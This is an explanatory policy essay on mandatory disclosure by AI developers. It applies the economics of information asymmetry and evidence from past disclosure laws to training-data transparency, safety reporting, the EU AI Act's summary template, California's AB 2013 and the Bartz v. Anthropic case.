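# Mandatory Disclosure by AI Developers: Designing, Checking and Enforcing the Laws

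## What AI developers know that others cannot check

Mandatory disclosure is a legal duty to give specified information to the public, a regulator or another named recipient. Governments use it where one side knows something that matters to the other and has reasons to withhold it. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) traces the practice in the United States back to the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906. It now covers company accounts, loan terms, the nutrients in food and much else. In recent years the European Union and several US states have extended it to AI developers, the companies or groups that train AI models.

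A model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, often many billions, rather than on rules a programmer wrote. Training sets those numbers. A computer runs the model on an example, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden, compares the output with the right answer and adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the next attempt closer. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The examples are called training data. For a chatbot, they include web pages, books and computer code, and later in training, sample conversations and people's ratings of answers. Training compute is the amount of calculation training takes. Engineers count it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and legislators use it as a rough gauge of capability when deciding which models a law should cover.

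A trained model is a file of numbers. Nobody can read from it which books the model was trained on or what the model will do when a user asks for something unusual. But the developer knows from its records what it downloaded and from where, how the model did in tests before release, which faults its staff found, and what newer models are doing inside the company. Outsiders see only the product and whatever the developer chooses to publish. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one party knows facts relevant to a decision that the other cannot observe or check.

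### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to show what this kind of asymmetry can do to a market. (A "lemon" is American slang for a bad car.) An owner learns over months of driving whether a car is good. Buyers cannot tell, so good and bad cars sell for the same price, which benefits the owners of bad ones.

To put his numerical example in dollars, suppose that used cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly over that range, and that each car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. Every car should then be sold. At a price of $2,000, all the owners are willing to sell, but the average car is worth $1,000 to its owner and $1,500 to a buyer, so buyers won't pay $2,000. If the price falls to $1,500, the owners of the best cars withdraw, and the remaining cars are worth an average of $750 to their owners and $1,125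 to buyers. If it falls to $1,125, more owners withdraw. At any price p up to $2,000, the cars on offer are worth an average of p/2 to their owners and 3/2 × p/2 = 3p/4 to buyers, which is always less than p, so no cars are sold.

Trade fails here because the owners know more than the buyers. If the owners knew as little as the buyers, they would value any car at the average, $1,000, the buyers would value it at $1,500, and the two sides would trade at a price in between. The difference in knowledge also hurts honest sellers. Akerlof counts the lost trade, here a gain of $500 per car, as the major cost of dishonest dealing, in addition to what cheated buyers lose.

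### Why good sellers might disclose anyway

Sellers of good cars can respond by proving that their cars are good. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, modeled a seller who may stay silent or be vague but cannot lie, because the seller guarantees the statement and anyone can check it for free after the sale. In his example, a single seller offers closed boxes of apples, and buyers know only that each box holds between 0 and 100. If the label is blank, a buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because with even three apples inside the seller could have written "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, "at least six" must mean exactly six. The seller foresees this and so writes the true number, even when it is low.

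When there are several sellers, those with the most apples label their boxes first. Suppose five sellers have boxes of 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 apples. While no box has a label, buyers pay for the average, 60, so the sellers with 100 and 80 gain by labelling theirs. The average of the unlabelled boxes then falls to 40, so the seller with 60 labels too. That lowers the average to 30, and the seller with 40 follows. Only the box of 20 is left, and buyers can infer roughly what is in it from the missing label. Economists call this unravelling. Dranove and Jin credit the result to Grossman and to Paul Milgrom, who published his own version in the same year. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) reviews the wider family of models in which sellers choose which checkable facts to show.

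If the argument held for AI, a law against false statements would be enough. Developers with licensed data and careful testing would advertise them, customers would assume that developers who didn't mention them lacked them, and a disclosure law would add only paperwork.

Evidence from ordinary markets gives limited support to the theory that sellers will disclose voluntarily because buyers assume the worst of those who don't. Before US law required nutrition labels, many makers of fattier salad dressings left the fat content off the bottle. The unlabelled dressings still varied widely in fat, and the fattiest lost sales once their makers had to print the figure, so buyers had evidently not been assuming the worst. Dranove and Jin also report that only about half of American health maintenance organisations, a type of health insurer, chose to publish quality scores. Salad dressing is also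 an easy case, because fat content is a single number that a laboratory can check cheaply.

### Where the argument fails for AI

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions that unravelling depends on, including free disclosure, a single scale of quality, sellers who know their own quality completely, and buyers who will pay for any improvement and draw the right conclusion from a seller's silence. Grossman's version also requires sellers' statements to be checkable. Nearly all of these assumptions fit AI poorly, though some of the failures matter more than others.

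The difficulty of checking claims is the most serious of these problems. Grossman accepts that the lemons problem returns when claims cost too much to verify and sellers offer no warranty. A customer cannot confirm, before or after paying, that a developer removed pirated books from its training data, or that it tested whether a model could help with biological weapons and found that it gave little help. A legal duty to disclose does not solve this by itself. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014), in *Disclosure*, favour disclosure in general but call a mandate useless against an information asymmetry when nobody can tell whether the information is accurate.

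Grossman's remedy for quality that nobody can verify is a warranty. A car maker cannot easily prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, and then only the breakdown needs checking. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) reports that AI suppliers have similarly resorted to unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales. An indemnity protects the customer who signs the contract, but it does not help a novelist find out whether the developer copied her book.

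Disclosure also has costs. Suppose that labelling a box costs each of the five apple sellers as much as 25 apples are worth. The sellers with 100 and 80 still label. The seller with 60 would be left with 35 after the cost, and does better in the unlabelled group, where the average is 40. The process stops there, so the unlabelled boxes now include mediocre ones as well as bad ones. For an AI developer, the cost comes from what others do with the information. A developer that names its data sources gives copyright owners grounds to sue and shows competitors where to find good material. One that publishes a failed safety test may give someone evidence for a lawsuit. These costs are hard to estimate, but they do not have to be large to stop the chain of disclosure.

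A whole industry can be reluctant to disclose information even when disclosure is free. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette manufacturers, none of which wanted to discuss long-term harm, even if its product was less harmful than the others, because the subject itself puts customers off. A developer with a comparatively safe model has much the same reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risks.

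Then there is the question of who gets hurt. Unravelling works through what buyers will pay, and many of the people whom AI may harm buy nothing: the novelist, the target of a fraud that uses a cloned voice, the inhabitants of a city after an attack that a model made easier. Buyers may even gain from the thing that harms others, since a model that learned from unlicensed novels could well write better prose. Tomei and colleagues treat AI risk as a market failure for this reason among others. They write the value of an AI investment as

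RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is how widely the return may vary, and λ is how strongly the investor dislikes that variation. RAV stands for risk-adjusted value. Harm to strangers lowers it only if somebody makes the firm pay for the harm.

Buyers are also less suspicious than the theory assumes, because people notice information they are given far more readily than information that is missing. Loewenstein and colleagues cite research on films that studios release without first showing them to critics. Studios do this when they expect bad reviews, and filmgoers should infer as much, yet these films initially do better than films that critics have seen and mostly disliked.

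The last assumption, which mandates rely on as well as markets, is that developers know their own models. They do not fully know them, and what they know depends on how much they test. Dranove and Jin describe economic models in which a duty to publish every finding leads sellers to investigate less. A drug company that must report all side effects, for example, might run fewer studies of them. A legislator who wants developers to disclose risks therefore has to consider requiring tests too.

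### An experiment with AI lemons

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, ran an experiment to see what users would do with true disclosures from developers. They recruited 330 people online and gave each of them 30 yes-or-no judgements about whether a picture of skin showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was fake. For each one, participants could answer alone or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, called lemons, 15%. In earlier studies, unaided people were right 50% to 60% of the time on these tasks. Participants earned 30 coins for each correct answer and learned after every decision whether it was right.

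The researchers varied how many of the ten systems were lemons and how much information participants saw. Some saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system but also for one lemon in three. Those high-scoring lemons represented products that do well on benchmarks but badly in use. A group of 30, for whom nine of the ten systems were lemons, saw a data quality score as well, and could identify the good system with certainty by using both scores.

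| Lemons among the ten systems | Chance that a system with a high accuracy score is good | Extra coins per ten decisions when participants saw the score (maximum earnings 300) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 in 8 | 36.4 |
| 6 | 4 in 6 | 23.8 |
| 9 | 1 in 4 | 8.0 (not statistically significant) |

Participants who saw the accuracy score delegated better, though no more often, because they avoided the systems with low scores. With three lemons in the pool, this gave them a little over one extra right answer in ten. The effect was big enough to offset a doubling of the lemons from three to six. Without any score, participants learned surprisingly little in 30 rounds. They overestimated how common lemons were when lemons were rare and underestimated it when lemons were plentiful.

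In the market with nine lemons, participants who saw both scores earned 91.4 more coins per ten decisions, equivalent to about three more right answers. They could identify a system that was right nine times in ten, but they handed over only 57.7% of their decisions. This reluctance cost them an average of 147 coins each. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a liking for control and leftover distrust could explain it, but the experiment did not test these explanations.

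The experiment studied buyers. The researchers held prices and sellers fixed, so the market could not collapse as Akerlof described, and they made the scores truthful, which a real developer's customers cannot count on. The bad products were also unusually bad. A system that answers 15% of two-way questions correctly is worse than no system, since a coin toss gets half of them right, and a merely weak product would probably be harder to notice. I would not apply the exact figures to real markets, but they suggest that a short, reliable statement can help people choose even if it is incomplete, and that it helps least where bad products are most common.

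### A past fact, a testable product and a forecast

What exactly a developer is hiding depends on why anyone wants to know.

Copyright disputes depend on whether the developer copied a particular work to train on it. That is a question about the past, and the answer is usually in company files such as download logs, dataset lists and purchase records. Someone with access to those files could settle most cases, if the developer kept them in order. The owner of the work has no such access. She can prompt the finished model and look for passages that resemble her own, but finding none proves little, because a model trained on a book cannot always reproduce it. The difficulty is getting access to the records and deciding how much detail to demand, from a broad summary down to individual works.

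Outsiders can check product safety more easily. A hospital can run a diagnostic model on its own past cases and count the errors. Single users learn slowly, as the participants in the experiment did, but a testing organisation can pool results from many users. Outside tests still miss a good deal, including faults that the developer found before release and weaknesses in the training data that show up only on unfamiliar cases. The data-quality score in the experiment roughly represented such weaknesses. A developer can also change a model without changing its name, which makes earlier test results out of date.

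Even a developer cannot settle a question of catastrophic risk from its own files. The claim that a model is unlikely to help someone kill thousands of people is a forecast about an event that has not happened and, with luck, never will. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a similar problem with a doctor who calls a patient ideal for a clinical trial, since nobody can verify that the doctor believes it and is not simply after the referral fee. Checking after the sale, as Grossman's buyers do, comes too late, and a warranty is worth no more than the company's assets. Some of these models have never been released outside the company, so no customer or outside tester has used them. A developer can hand over the tests, results, assumptions and safeguards behind its forecast. Outsiders with enough access can then establish whether the tests took place and whether the conclusion follows from them,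 but whether the forecast is right remains a matter of judgement, even for the developer.

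## Deciding who will use the information and what they need

A disclosure law works only if somebody reads the information and acts on it. Its drafters therefore first have to decide who will use the information, which decision it should change, and what minimum information would change that decision.

*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes disclosure as a cycle. A law makes a company publish something new. Users are supposed to notice it, work out what it means for them and change what they do. The company is then supposed to notice the change, work out the reason and respond. Any of these steps can fail, or people can respond in ways that don't serve the law's purpose. For example, a nutrition label has no effect if shoppers ignore it. If they use it to pick cookies with fewer calories but more saturated fat, their choices change but don't bring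 the reduction in heart disease that the US Congress wanted.

People are more likely to use information if it is valuable to them, they can understand it, and it reaches them when and where they decide. A family buying a house may well care about pollution from a nearby factory, but figures in a government database do not help if nobody mentions them at the viewing.

### A novelist's question

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts disclosures about training data into five levels. Two describe the data, and the other three give some kind of access to it. A novelist, for example, might want to know whether a developer trained a model on her book.

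A dataset description gives the data's rough size, the kinds of sources, whether it includes copyrighted works or personal information, and what the developer filtered out. The novelist learns from it that the data includes books and that some are in copyright. But copyright begins as soon as an author creates a work, so almost any collection of recent books contains copyrighted ones, and she has learned hardly anything about whether hers is included.

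A supply-chain description covers when and from whom the developer collected the data, which licences and contracts it holds, and who labelled the data and for what pay. This may help her more, because she can look up her title if the developer names a collection of pirated books that has a public catalogue. But if the developer mentions only text from the public web, she cannot tell whether somebody had posted a copy there.

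A membership query asks whether a particular work or record was in the training data. The novelist submits her book and gets the yes or no she wanted, but the answer depends on what counts as a match. If short passages count, quotations in a review could produce a yes even though the developer never had the book, while a search for only long identical passages will miss translations and reworded copies. Shen and colleagues cite experiments in which language models reproduced passages that a search of the training data for matching runs of words would not have found. A developer could therefore train on disguised copies and still answer no, and nobody can check the answer without access to the data.

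Subset access means the developer hands over part of the data, such as a random sample. This can be very useful to an auditor, who needs only about 1,000 random documents to estimate the share of fiction to within about three percentage points. It is of little use to the novelist. If the sample contains 1% of all documents and the developer holds one copy of her book, the chance of finding it is 1%. With five copies, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. She would therefore learn very little if the book wasn't in the sample, although finding it would prove that the developer has it.

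With full access, an expert working for the novelist could search for translations and paraphrases and count the copies. The expert would also see all the other books in the data, any personal information, and the developer's choice of material, which competitors would like to know. But the expert might still not learn from the book's text where the copy came from or whether a licence covered it, because those facts are in contracts and purchase records. So full access, though the most intrusive level, does not replace the supply-chain description. The novelist needs the answer to one query and, if the answer is yes, the supply-chain record for one book.

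Even that may not get her paid. If US courts treat the training as fair use, which allows some copying without permission, she will know about the copying but have no claim.

### The specification gap

Shen and colleagues use the term "specification gap" for a mismatch between a law's stated aim and the disclosures needed to achieve it. They found no current policy that requires membership queries, although policies commonly aim to protect authors and people whose personal data developers may have used. For example, California's training-data law, AB 2013, requires developers to state whether their datasets include copyrighted material, which is too vague to help any individual author.

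A description of the training data is enough for some purposes. A customer who wants to avoid products trained on personal data needs only a truthful statement of whether such data was used, and someone worried about child labour in data labelling needs facts about the workers. But someone who wants to know whether their own name is in the data needs a way to search it, and an auditor checking whether the data represents the population needs a large random sample or the whole dataset.

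Test results are sometimes more useful than facts about the training data. Legislators who demand facts about data quality often want a model that does not discriminate, but a developer can correct for a skewed dataset during training, for example by giving more weight to examples from minorities, and can also end up with a biased model despite using representative data. A hospital worried about errors on older patients would do better to ask for test results on those patients.

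Legislators can close the gap by requiring more disclosure, or researchers can close it by finding ways to verify more from limited disclosure. Legislators can also promise less, though this option gets less attention. A law that requires only a general summary can still inform researchers and journalists, as long as nobody presents it as protection for individual authors.

### What older disclosure laws achieved

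Fung and colleagues reviewed research on eight US disclosure systems and rated how far each had changed behaviour in the way policymakers intended. They rated company accounts, restaurant hygiene grades and mortgage-lending data highly effective; nutrition labels, toxic-release reports and workplace chemical warnings moderately effective; and hospital safety reports and advance notice of plant closures ineffective. These ratings are judgements based on studies of very different kinds. The researchers also chose mature, heavily studied systems, so the share rated highly effective, three in eight, is not a new law's chance of success. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) extended the analysis to eighteen US and international policies and found such policies "frequently ineffective or counterproductive".

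In several of these cases, people other than the obvious readers acted on the information. Since 1975, US banks have had to report details of their mortgage lending, which now include the race, gender and income of borrowers. Community groups used the figures to press banks to lend more to minorities and in inner cities, but borrowers did not use them to choose a bank. Regulators could also take a bank's record into account when it applied to merge with another. Home-purchase loans to black borrowers rose by 94% between 1993 and 2000, and loans to Hispanic borrowers by 140%. How much of this the disclosures caused is uncertain, because low interest rates and government-backed loans also helped, and one study cited by Fung and colleagues found most of the increase at lenders not covered by the law that gave regulators this power.

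A 1986 law requires US manufacturers to report how many pounds of each toxic chemical every factory releases. The reports had no apparent effect on house prices, and residents seldom used them to put pressure on polluters. But investors reacted, and the companies concerned lost an average of $4.1 million each in market value on the day of the first reports. Forty companies with especially strong market reactions later cut their releases by an average of 1.84 pounds per thousand dollars of revenue, compared with 0.17 pounds for other firms in their industries. However, weight is a poor measure of danger. Journalists ranked the "worst polluters" by weight, which encouraged managers to reduce weight, sometimes by substituting chemicals that were no less toxic. Some of the reductions came only from changes in how companies calculated or reported their releases.

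Chemical warnings meant for workers turned out to be more useful to companies. In one test, 91 workers understood about two-thirds of the safety information. Many workers had little choice of job anyway. In a separate survey, 30% of employers had switched to safer chemicals. Chemical manufacturers and their industrial customers also began using the safety sheets to exchange information.

Timing and limited choice contributed a good deal to both failures. Few patients knew about the hospital reports. Hospital stays are often unplanned, and insurance and distance limit where patients can go. The law on plant closures gives workers 60 days' notice, which is usually too late to reverse the decision and leaves little time to find another job.

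### The restaurant grades

The restaurant grades became the standard example of successful disclosure. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants post their latest hygiene inspection grade (A, B or C) in the window. Cities in the county could decide whether to make posting compulsory, but inspectors issued grade cards throughout the county from January 1998.

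Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined inspection results and tax records for 13,544 restaurants with hospital admissions across California. Before the grades were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B, and inspection scores rose by about 5%. Inspectors might have become more generous, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions for food-borne illness and found that the grades had reduced them by 20%. Where posting was voluntary, the effects were only slightly smaller, as the theory of unravelling predicts, though owners there may have expected posting to become compulsory.

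Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26 and added reports of laboratory-confirmed illness. They found that a large salmonella outbreak, linked to eggs, had hit Southern California a few years before grading began and was already receding. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and by about 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades. They also found the same apparent effect when they applied the original method to Southern California counties that had not changed their grading.

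The original analysis compared Los Angeles with the rest of the state, and its statistical model left out a term. Ho and colleagues instead took the change in food-borne admissions in Los Angeles and subtracted the change in the rest of Southern California. They then subtracted the same difference for digestive illnesses unrelated to food, to remove anything that affected admissions in general. In logarithms, where a change of 0.01 is roughly 1%, the result is

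(−0.19 − (−0.19)) − (0.08 − 0.09) = 0.01

(or 0.02 before rounding), which is indistinguishable from no effect.

Jin and Leslie (2019), in their reply to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, maintain that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They accept that the difference from the rest of Southern California is not significant, and suggest that the grades may have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. Ho and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found no significant sign of them, but they had also reported in an earlier version of their paper that the better research designs lack the statistical power to detect even substantial effects. The evidence therefore neither establishes nor rules out a benefit to health.

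Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so there is still reason to think that diners and restaurants responded. But the hospital result was the main evidence that kitchens had become cleaner. Without that result, it is harder to rule out that scores rose because inspectors marked more generously. The Transparency Policy Project, which Fung, Graham and Weil direct, itself reports some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time. If a law makes AI developers publish test scores, those scores could also rise while the models change little.

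Nearly 30 jurisdictions had adopted restaurant grades by 2019. Participants had cited the illness finding in 61% of the adoption debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

How information reaches people also matters. In *Digitizing Disclosure*, researchers worked with San Francisco and the review site Yelp to put hygiene scores on restaurants' Yelp pages. Purchase intentions for restaurants with low scores fell by 12% relative to other restaurants. An explicit alert on the low-scoring restaurants' pages, using the same threshold for a low score, reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%.

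### The case against mandates, and the replies

Two American law professors think mandatory disclosure is a mistake. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, blame its failure on the politics that produce these laws, the incentives of the companies that carry them out, and ordinary people's limited ability to use what they receive, and say that mandates often harm the people they are meant to help. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015), in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, recommend that legislators decide which problems really need regulation and then look for something that would reduce them.

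They have plenty of examples. Shen and colleagues mention US federal home loans, where 50 different disclosure forms overwhelm borrowers and do not stop predatory lending. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also doubted the 20% fall in food poisoning years before Ho and colleagues published their reanalysis.

*Defending Disclosure*, in The Regulatory Review, replies that they overreach and ignore many situations in which disclosure seems to work. In *TMI?*, a review of their book, Bubb argues that the best design for disclosure is still an open question. He too had wondered why grades seemed to reduce illness so much more in Los Angeles than elsewhere.

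The critics' claim that disclosure "cannot be fixed" goes further than the evidence. They are most convincing about long documents that a law puts in front of busy people with no training in the subject. To the extent that the mortgage and pollution figures worked, they did so through groups that could analyse them and had some power over the companies. Neither case proves that disclosure alone was enough, and rules against discrimination also backed the mortgage data.

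If all the best AI models learned from as much of the internet as their developers could collect, a customer who objects to this has no better product to switch to. Companies may also respond to a mandate by disclosing too much to protect themselves. After the United States required food makers to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because over-reporting carried less risk than leaving it out. A developer could likewise make the true but useless statement that any of its datasets may contain copyrighted or personal material.

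### Choosing among recipients

Publication reaches the most people, and no official has to decide who deserves to know. Few customers will study how a developer filtered its data, but journalists, academics and charities may. Shen and colleagues recommend writing mandates with these intermediaries in mind. But competitors and attackers can also read a public document, so it often has to leave out the most useful details.

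*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sharing different amounts of safety information with different recipients. Governments would receive all of it, including the design, data, computing power and training methods of current and upcoming models. Other developers and independent experts would receive only information about risks and safeguards, including safety test results, incidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and an account of the safeguards and where they failed. Developers would have to contribute information to receive any, so that they could not learn from others' reports while withholding their own findings.

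The boundary is not always clear. A technique used as a safeguard can also improve the product, so a developer may not want rivals to see it. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge this problem but do not define the boundary precisely. Their proposed scheme has also not been tried, and their group included staff of Google DeepMind, one of the developers that would have to report.

Kolt and colleagues set four conditions for a government recipient: it must be able to keep secrets, understand the reports, respond to them with adequate powers and resources, and act independently. They expect governments to need considerable time and talent to meet these conditions. A report that a model can help design a pathogen does little good at an agency where nobody can assess the claim. Kolt and colleagues suggest that specialist agencies for cybersecurity and biosecurity might receive the reports in their own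 fields. Confidential reporting also makes it hard for the public to see whether the regulator did anything.

A rightsholder who asks whether a dataset includes her own work has a strong motive and needs very little information. To answer her, the developer has to keep a searchable index and decide who may query it and how many times, because a competitor with unlimited queries could work out much of what the dataset contains. Answering queries also helps only those rightsholders who suspect their work was used and take the trouble to ask.

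A business that builds a product on someone else's model is much like the industrial customers who used the chemical safety sheets. It usually has technical staff and a contract, and it may be able to switch suppliers. It needs to know where the model fails on tasks like its own and when the developer changes the model, but it has little need to know how the model is designed.

Different readers may need different amounts of detail on the same subject. When a developer tests whether its model can help with biological weapons, a regulator may need the full method and results, while the public can be told that the test took place and what the developer concluded. In the table below, the entries on training data follow Shen and colleagues, and those on catastrophic risk draw mainly on Kolt and colleagues.

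| Context | User | Decision | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Author or publisher | Whether to seek payment or sue | The answer to a membership query for the work and, if it is yes, the source of the copy and any licence |
| Copyright | Regulator | Whether to investigate a developer's licensing | A supply-chain description with sources, collection methods and licences |
| Product safety | Business building on the model | Whether to use the model, and for which tasks | Intended uses, known failures, test results on similar tasks, and notice of changes |
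| Product safety | Individual customer | Which product to choose | A simple, comparable rating at the point of choice, from a tester the customer trusts |
| Catastrophic risk | Government agency | Whether to call for more tests or intervene | Test methods and results, safeguards, and details of current and upcoming models |
| Catastrophic risk | Independent expert | Whether to advise the government that the developer's conclusion is sound | Test methods and results, the assumptions behind the conclusion, safeguards and known failures |
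| Catastrophic risk | Another developer | Whether to change its own tests or safeguards | Incidents, near misses, newly found dangerous capabilities, and safeguards that worked or failed |

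## Drafting a training-data disclosure for copyright

The EU and California both require developers to publish a training-data summary, which describes the material used to train a model without listing every work. An author won't be able to learn from either summary whether a developer copied her book, though she may learn where to look. Several legislatures are considering stronger duties, but they differ on who should ask whether a work was used, who should search for the answer, and what should happen when nobody can produce one.

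### The EU template

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. According to recital 107, part of the Act's preamble, the summary should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, but it should also protect trade secrets and be "generally comprehensive" instead of technically detailed. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) implements this compromise with a form that developers must complete, even for free and open-source models. They must cover data from every stage of training, whether or not anyone owns rights in it.

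The form begins with general information: the developer, the model, the languages in the data, the kinds of content and the latest date of collection. Developers give the amount of data only in broad ranges. For text, the choices are under 1 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The range covers all sources together, so readers cannot work out how much came from each.

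The main part of the form covers data sources, and the detail required depends on the type of source. Public datasets are collections that a third party has compiled and anyone can download free. The developer must name and link to any that exceeds 3% of all the public data of its kind (text, images, audio or video) used in training. Smaller ones need only a general description. If a developer uses 10 trillion tokens of public text, it has to name only collections above 300 billion tokens, or about 2.3 million books at 130,000 tokens each.

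For data licensed from rightsholders or their representatives, the developer states only that it has such licences and whether they cover text, images or something else. The European Commission reasons that these rightsholders already know, because they are parties to the contracts. For private datasets obtained in other ways, the developer names those that are publicly known and describes the rest in general terms.

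Developers also collect data themselves with crawlers, programs that visit web pages and copy them. They must name their crawlers, describe how these handle paywalls and requests not to copy, give the dates of collection, and list domain names such as example.com. The list must cover the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies must list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. After crawling 20 million domains, a large company would list 2 million of them and a small one 1,000.

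The domain list covers only crawls by the developer or on its behalf. Ready-made copies of the web, such as those published by the non-profit Common Crawl, count as public datasets, for which the developer need only give a name and a link.

Shorter sections cover data from users, synthetic data (material that another AI model generated) and everything else, including books the developer scanned itself. The last part of the form covers data handling. EU copyright law lets companies copy works for automated analysis unless the rightsholder has reserved that right, and developers must describe how they detect and respect such reservations, as well as their measures to remove illegal content.

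Developers do not have to list individual works on the form. The European Commission considers that listing them would go beyond the "summary" in the Act, and the AI Office will not check whether particular works were in the data. Developers are encouraged, but not required, to tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped content from domains not listed on the form. Such a request resembles a membership query for a website.

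The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has had power to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the EU market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027. These developers may omit information that is unavailable or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve, as long as they explain the gaps. A developer that trains a model further must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a significant change.

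### California's twelve items

California's AB 2013 is much shorter. California's *Civil Code section 3111* requires developers to post documentation on their websites before they make a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, available to Californians, whether free or paid. Developers also had to document systems released since the start of 2022, with a deadline of 1 January 2026. The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets, covering at least these items:

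1. their sources or owners
2. how they further the system's intended purpose
3. the number of data points, in general ranges if the developer prefers
4. the types of data points
5. whether they include anything protected by copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, which describes groups of people without identifying anyone
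9. whether the developer cleaned or modified them, and why
10. when the data was collected, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used them
12. whether it used synthetic data

A developer can answer five of the twelve (items 5 to 8 and 12) with little more than a yes or no.

The law covers generative systems of any size, including a start-up's image generator that would not count as a general-purpose model in the EU. It makes no allowance for small companies. It exempts systems whose sole purpose is security or operating aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies.

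The phrase "high-level summary" causes most of the uncertainty. Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law does not define "high-level" and has no provisions on trade secrets. A developer might therefore rely on "high-level" to give its source as "publicly accessible websites", while a rightsholder might rely on the words "sources or owners of the datasets" to expect the name of every dataset. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has challenged the law in *xAI v. Bonta*.

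An earlier draft of the law required more. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), an analysis of the June 2024 version, shows that the draft covered AI systems in general and required sample values from the data, a description of any cleaning, and the last date of use as well as the first. Industry groups wanted the bill limited to high-risk systems and warned that it would expose business strategies. The final text dropped all of these requirements and applied only to generative systems. This suggests that legislators settled for less detail, but developers can't infer from it how little is enough.

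Copyright was also only one of the bill's concerns. The bill's author presented it mainly as a way for consumers to judge and compare AI products, and the California Labor Federation supported it because of personal data and bias. Those readers may find a yes-or-no answer about personal information useful, but a yes about copyright is still too vague to help a novelist.

### One model under both laws

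Suppose a large developer releases a new text model in Europe and California. It used 9 trillion tokens from its own crawl of 20 million domains, 50 billion tokens from a newspaper's archive under licence, and 2 trillion tokens of synthetic text from another company's commercial model. In the EU it would tick the box for more than 10 trillion tokens. The rest of the two summaries would look roughly like this:

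| Source | EU template | AB 2013 | What a rightsholder still cannot learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, kinds of website, and the 2 million domains with the most content | A source, perhaps only "public websites"; that the data includes copyrighted material; dates | Which pages and works the developer used, and the names of the other 18 million domains |
| Licensed news archive | That the developer has a licence for text | That it licensed data and, on a strict reading, the newspaper's name | Which articles it received, and on what terms |
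| Synthetic text | The name of the model that wrote it, with a link to that model's summary if there is one | That the developer used synthetic data | Which works the other model learned from |

A novelist who has posted two chapters of her book on her small website will probably not find the site among the 2 million domains listed. If someone has uploaded a pirated copy of the whole book to a large file-sharing site, she may find that site on the list. She would know that the developer took something from the site, but not whether it took her book.

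A freelance journalist who wrote for the newspaper may still own the rights to his articles, depending on his contract, but he did not negotiate the licence and may never have heard of it. The Commission's reason for requiring developers to disclose so little about licensed data therefore does not apply to him. California's law could help him more if the developer names the newspaper as a source or owner.

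Tracing the synthetic text leads to the training-data summary for the model that generated it, and that summary has the same limitations. If that model reached the EU market before August 2025, there may be no summary until August 2027.

If the developer had used a Common Crawl snapshot instead of its own crawler, it would not have had to list any domains. The novelist could search for her site in Common Crawl's public index, which is not limited to the largest 10% of domains. But developers usually discard much of what a crawl contains, and the EU template requires them to describe only their general approach to selecting data. She would learn that her chapters were available to the developer, but not whether they survived the filtering.

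### What Bartz v. Anthropic revealed

Rightsholders have learned much more from lawsuits. In a US civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its staff under oath, a process called discovery. This forces developers to disclose information, but only to people who have already sued.

In August 2024, three authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, basing their claim on Books3, a collection of pirated books inside a public dataset. Anthropic's public description of its Claude 3 models, published that March, mentioned public information from the internet, non-public data from third parties, data from labelling services and contractors, and data it had generated itself. The evidence in *Bartz v. Anthropic* was far more specific. According to Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling, Anthropic obtained the 196,640 books in Books3 in 2021, and then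 at least five million copies from Library Genesis, a pirate library. In 2022 it downloaded at least two million more from another pirate collection. It later bought millions of print books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages.

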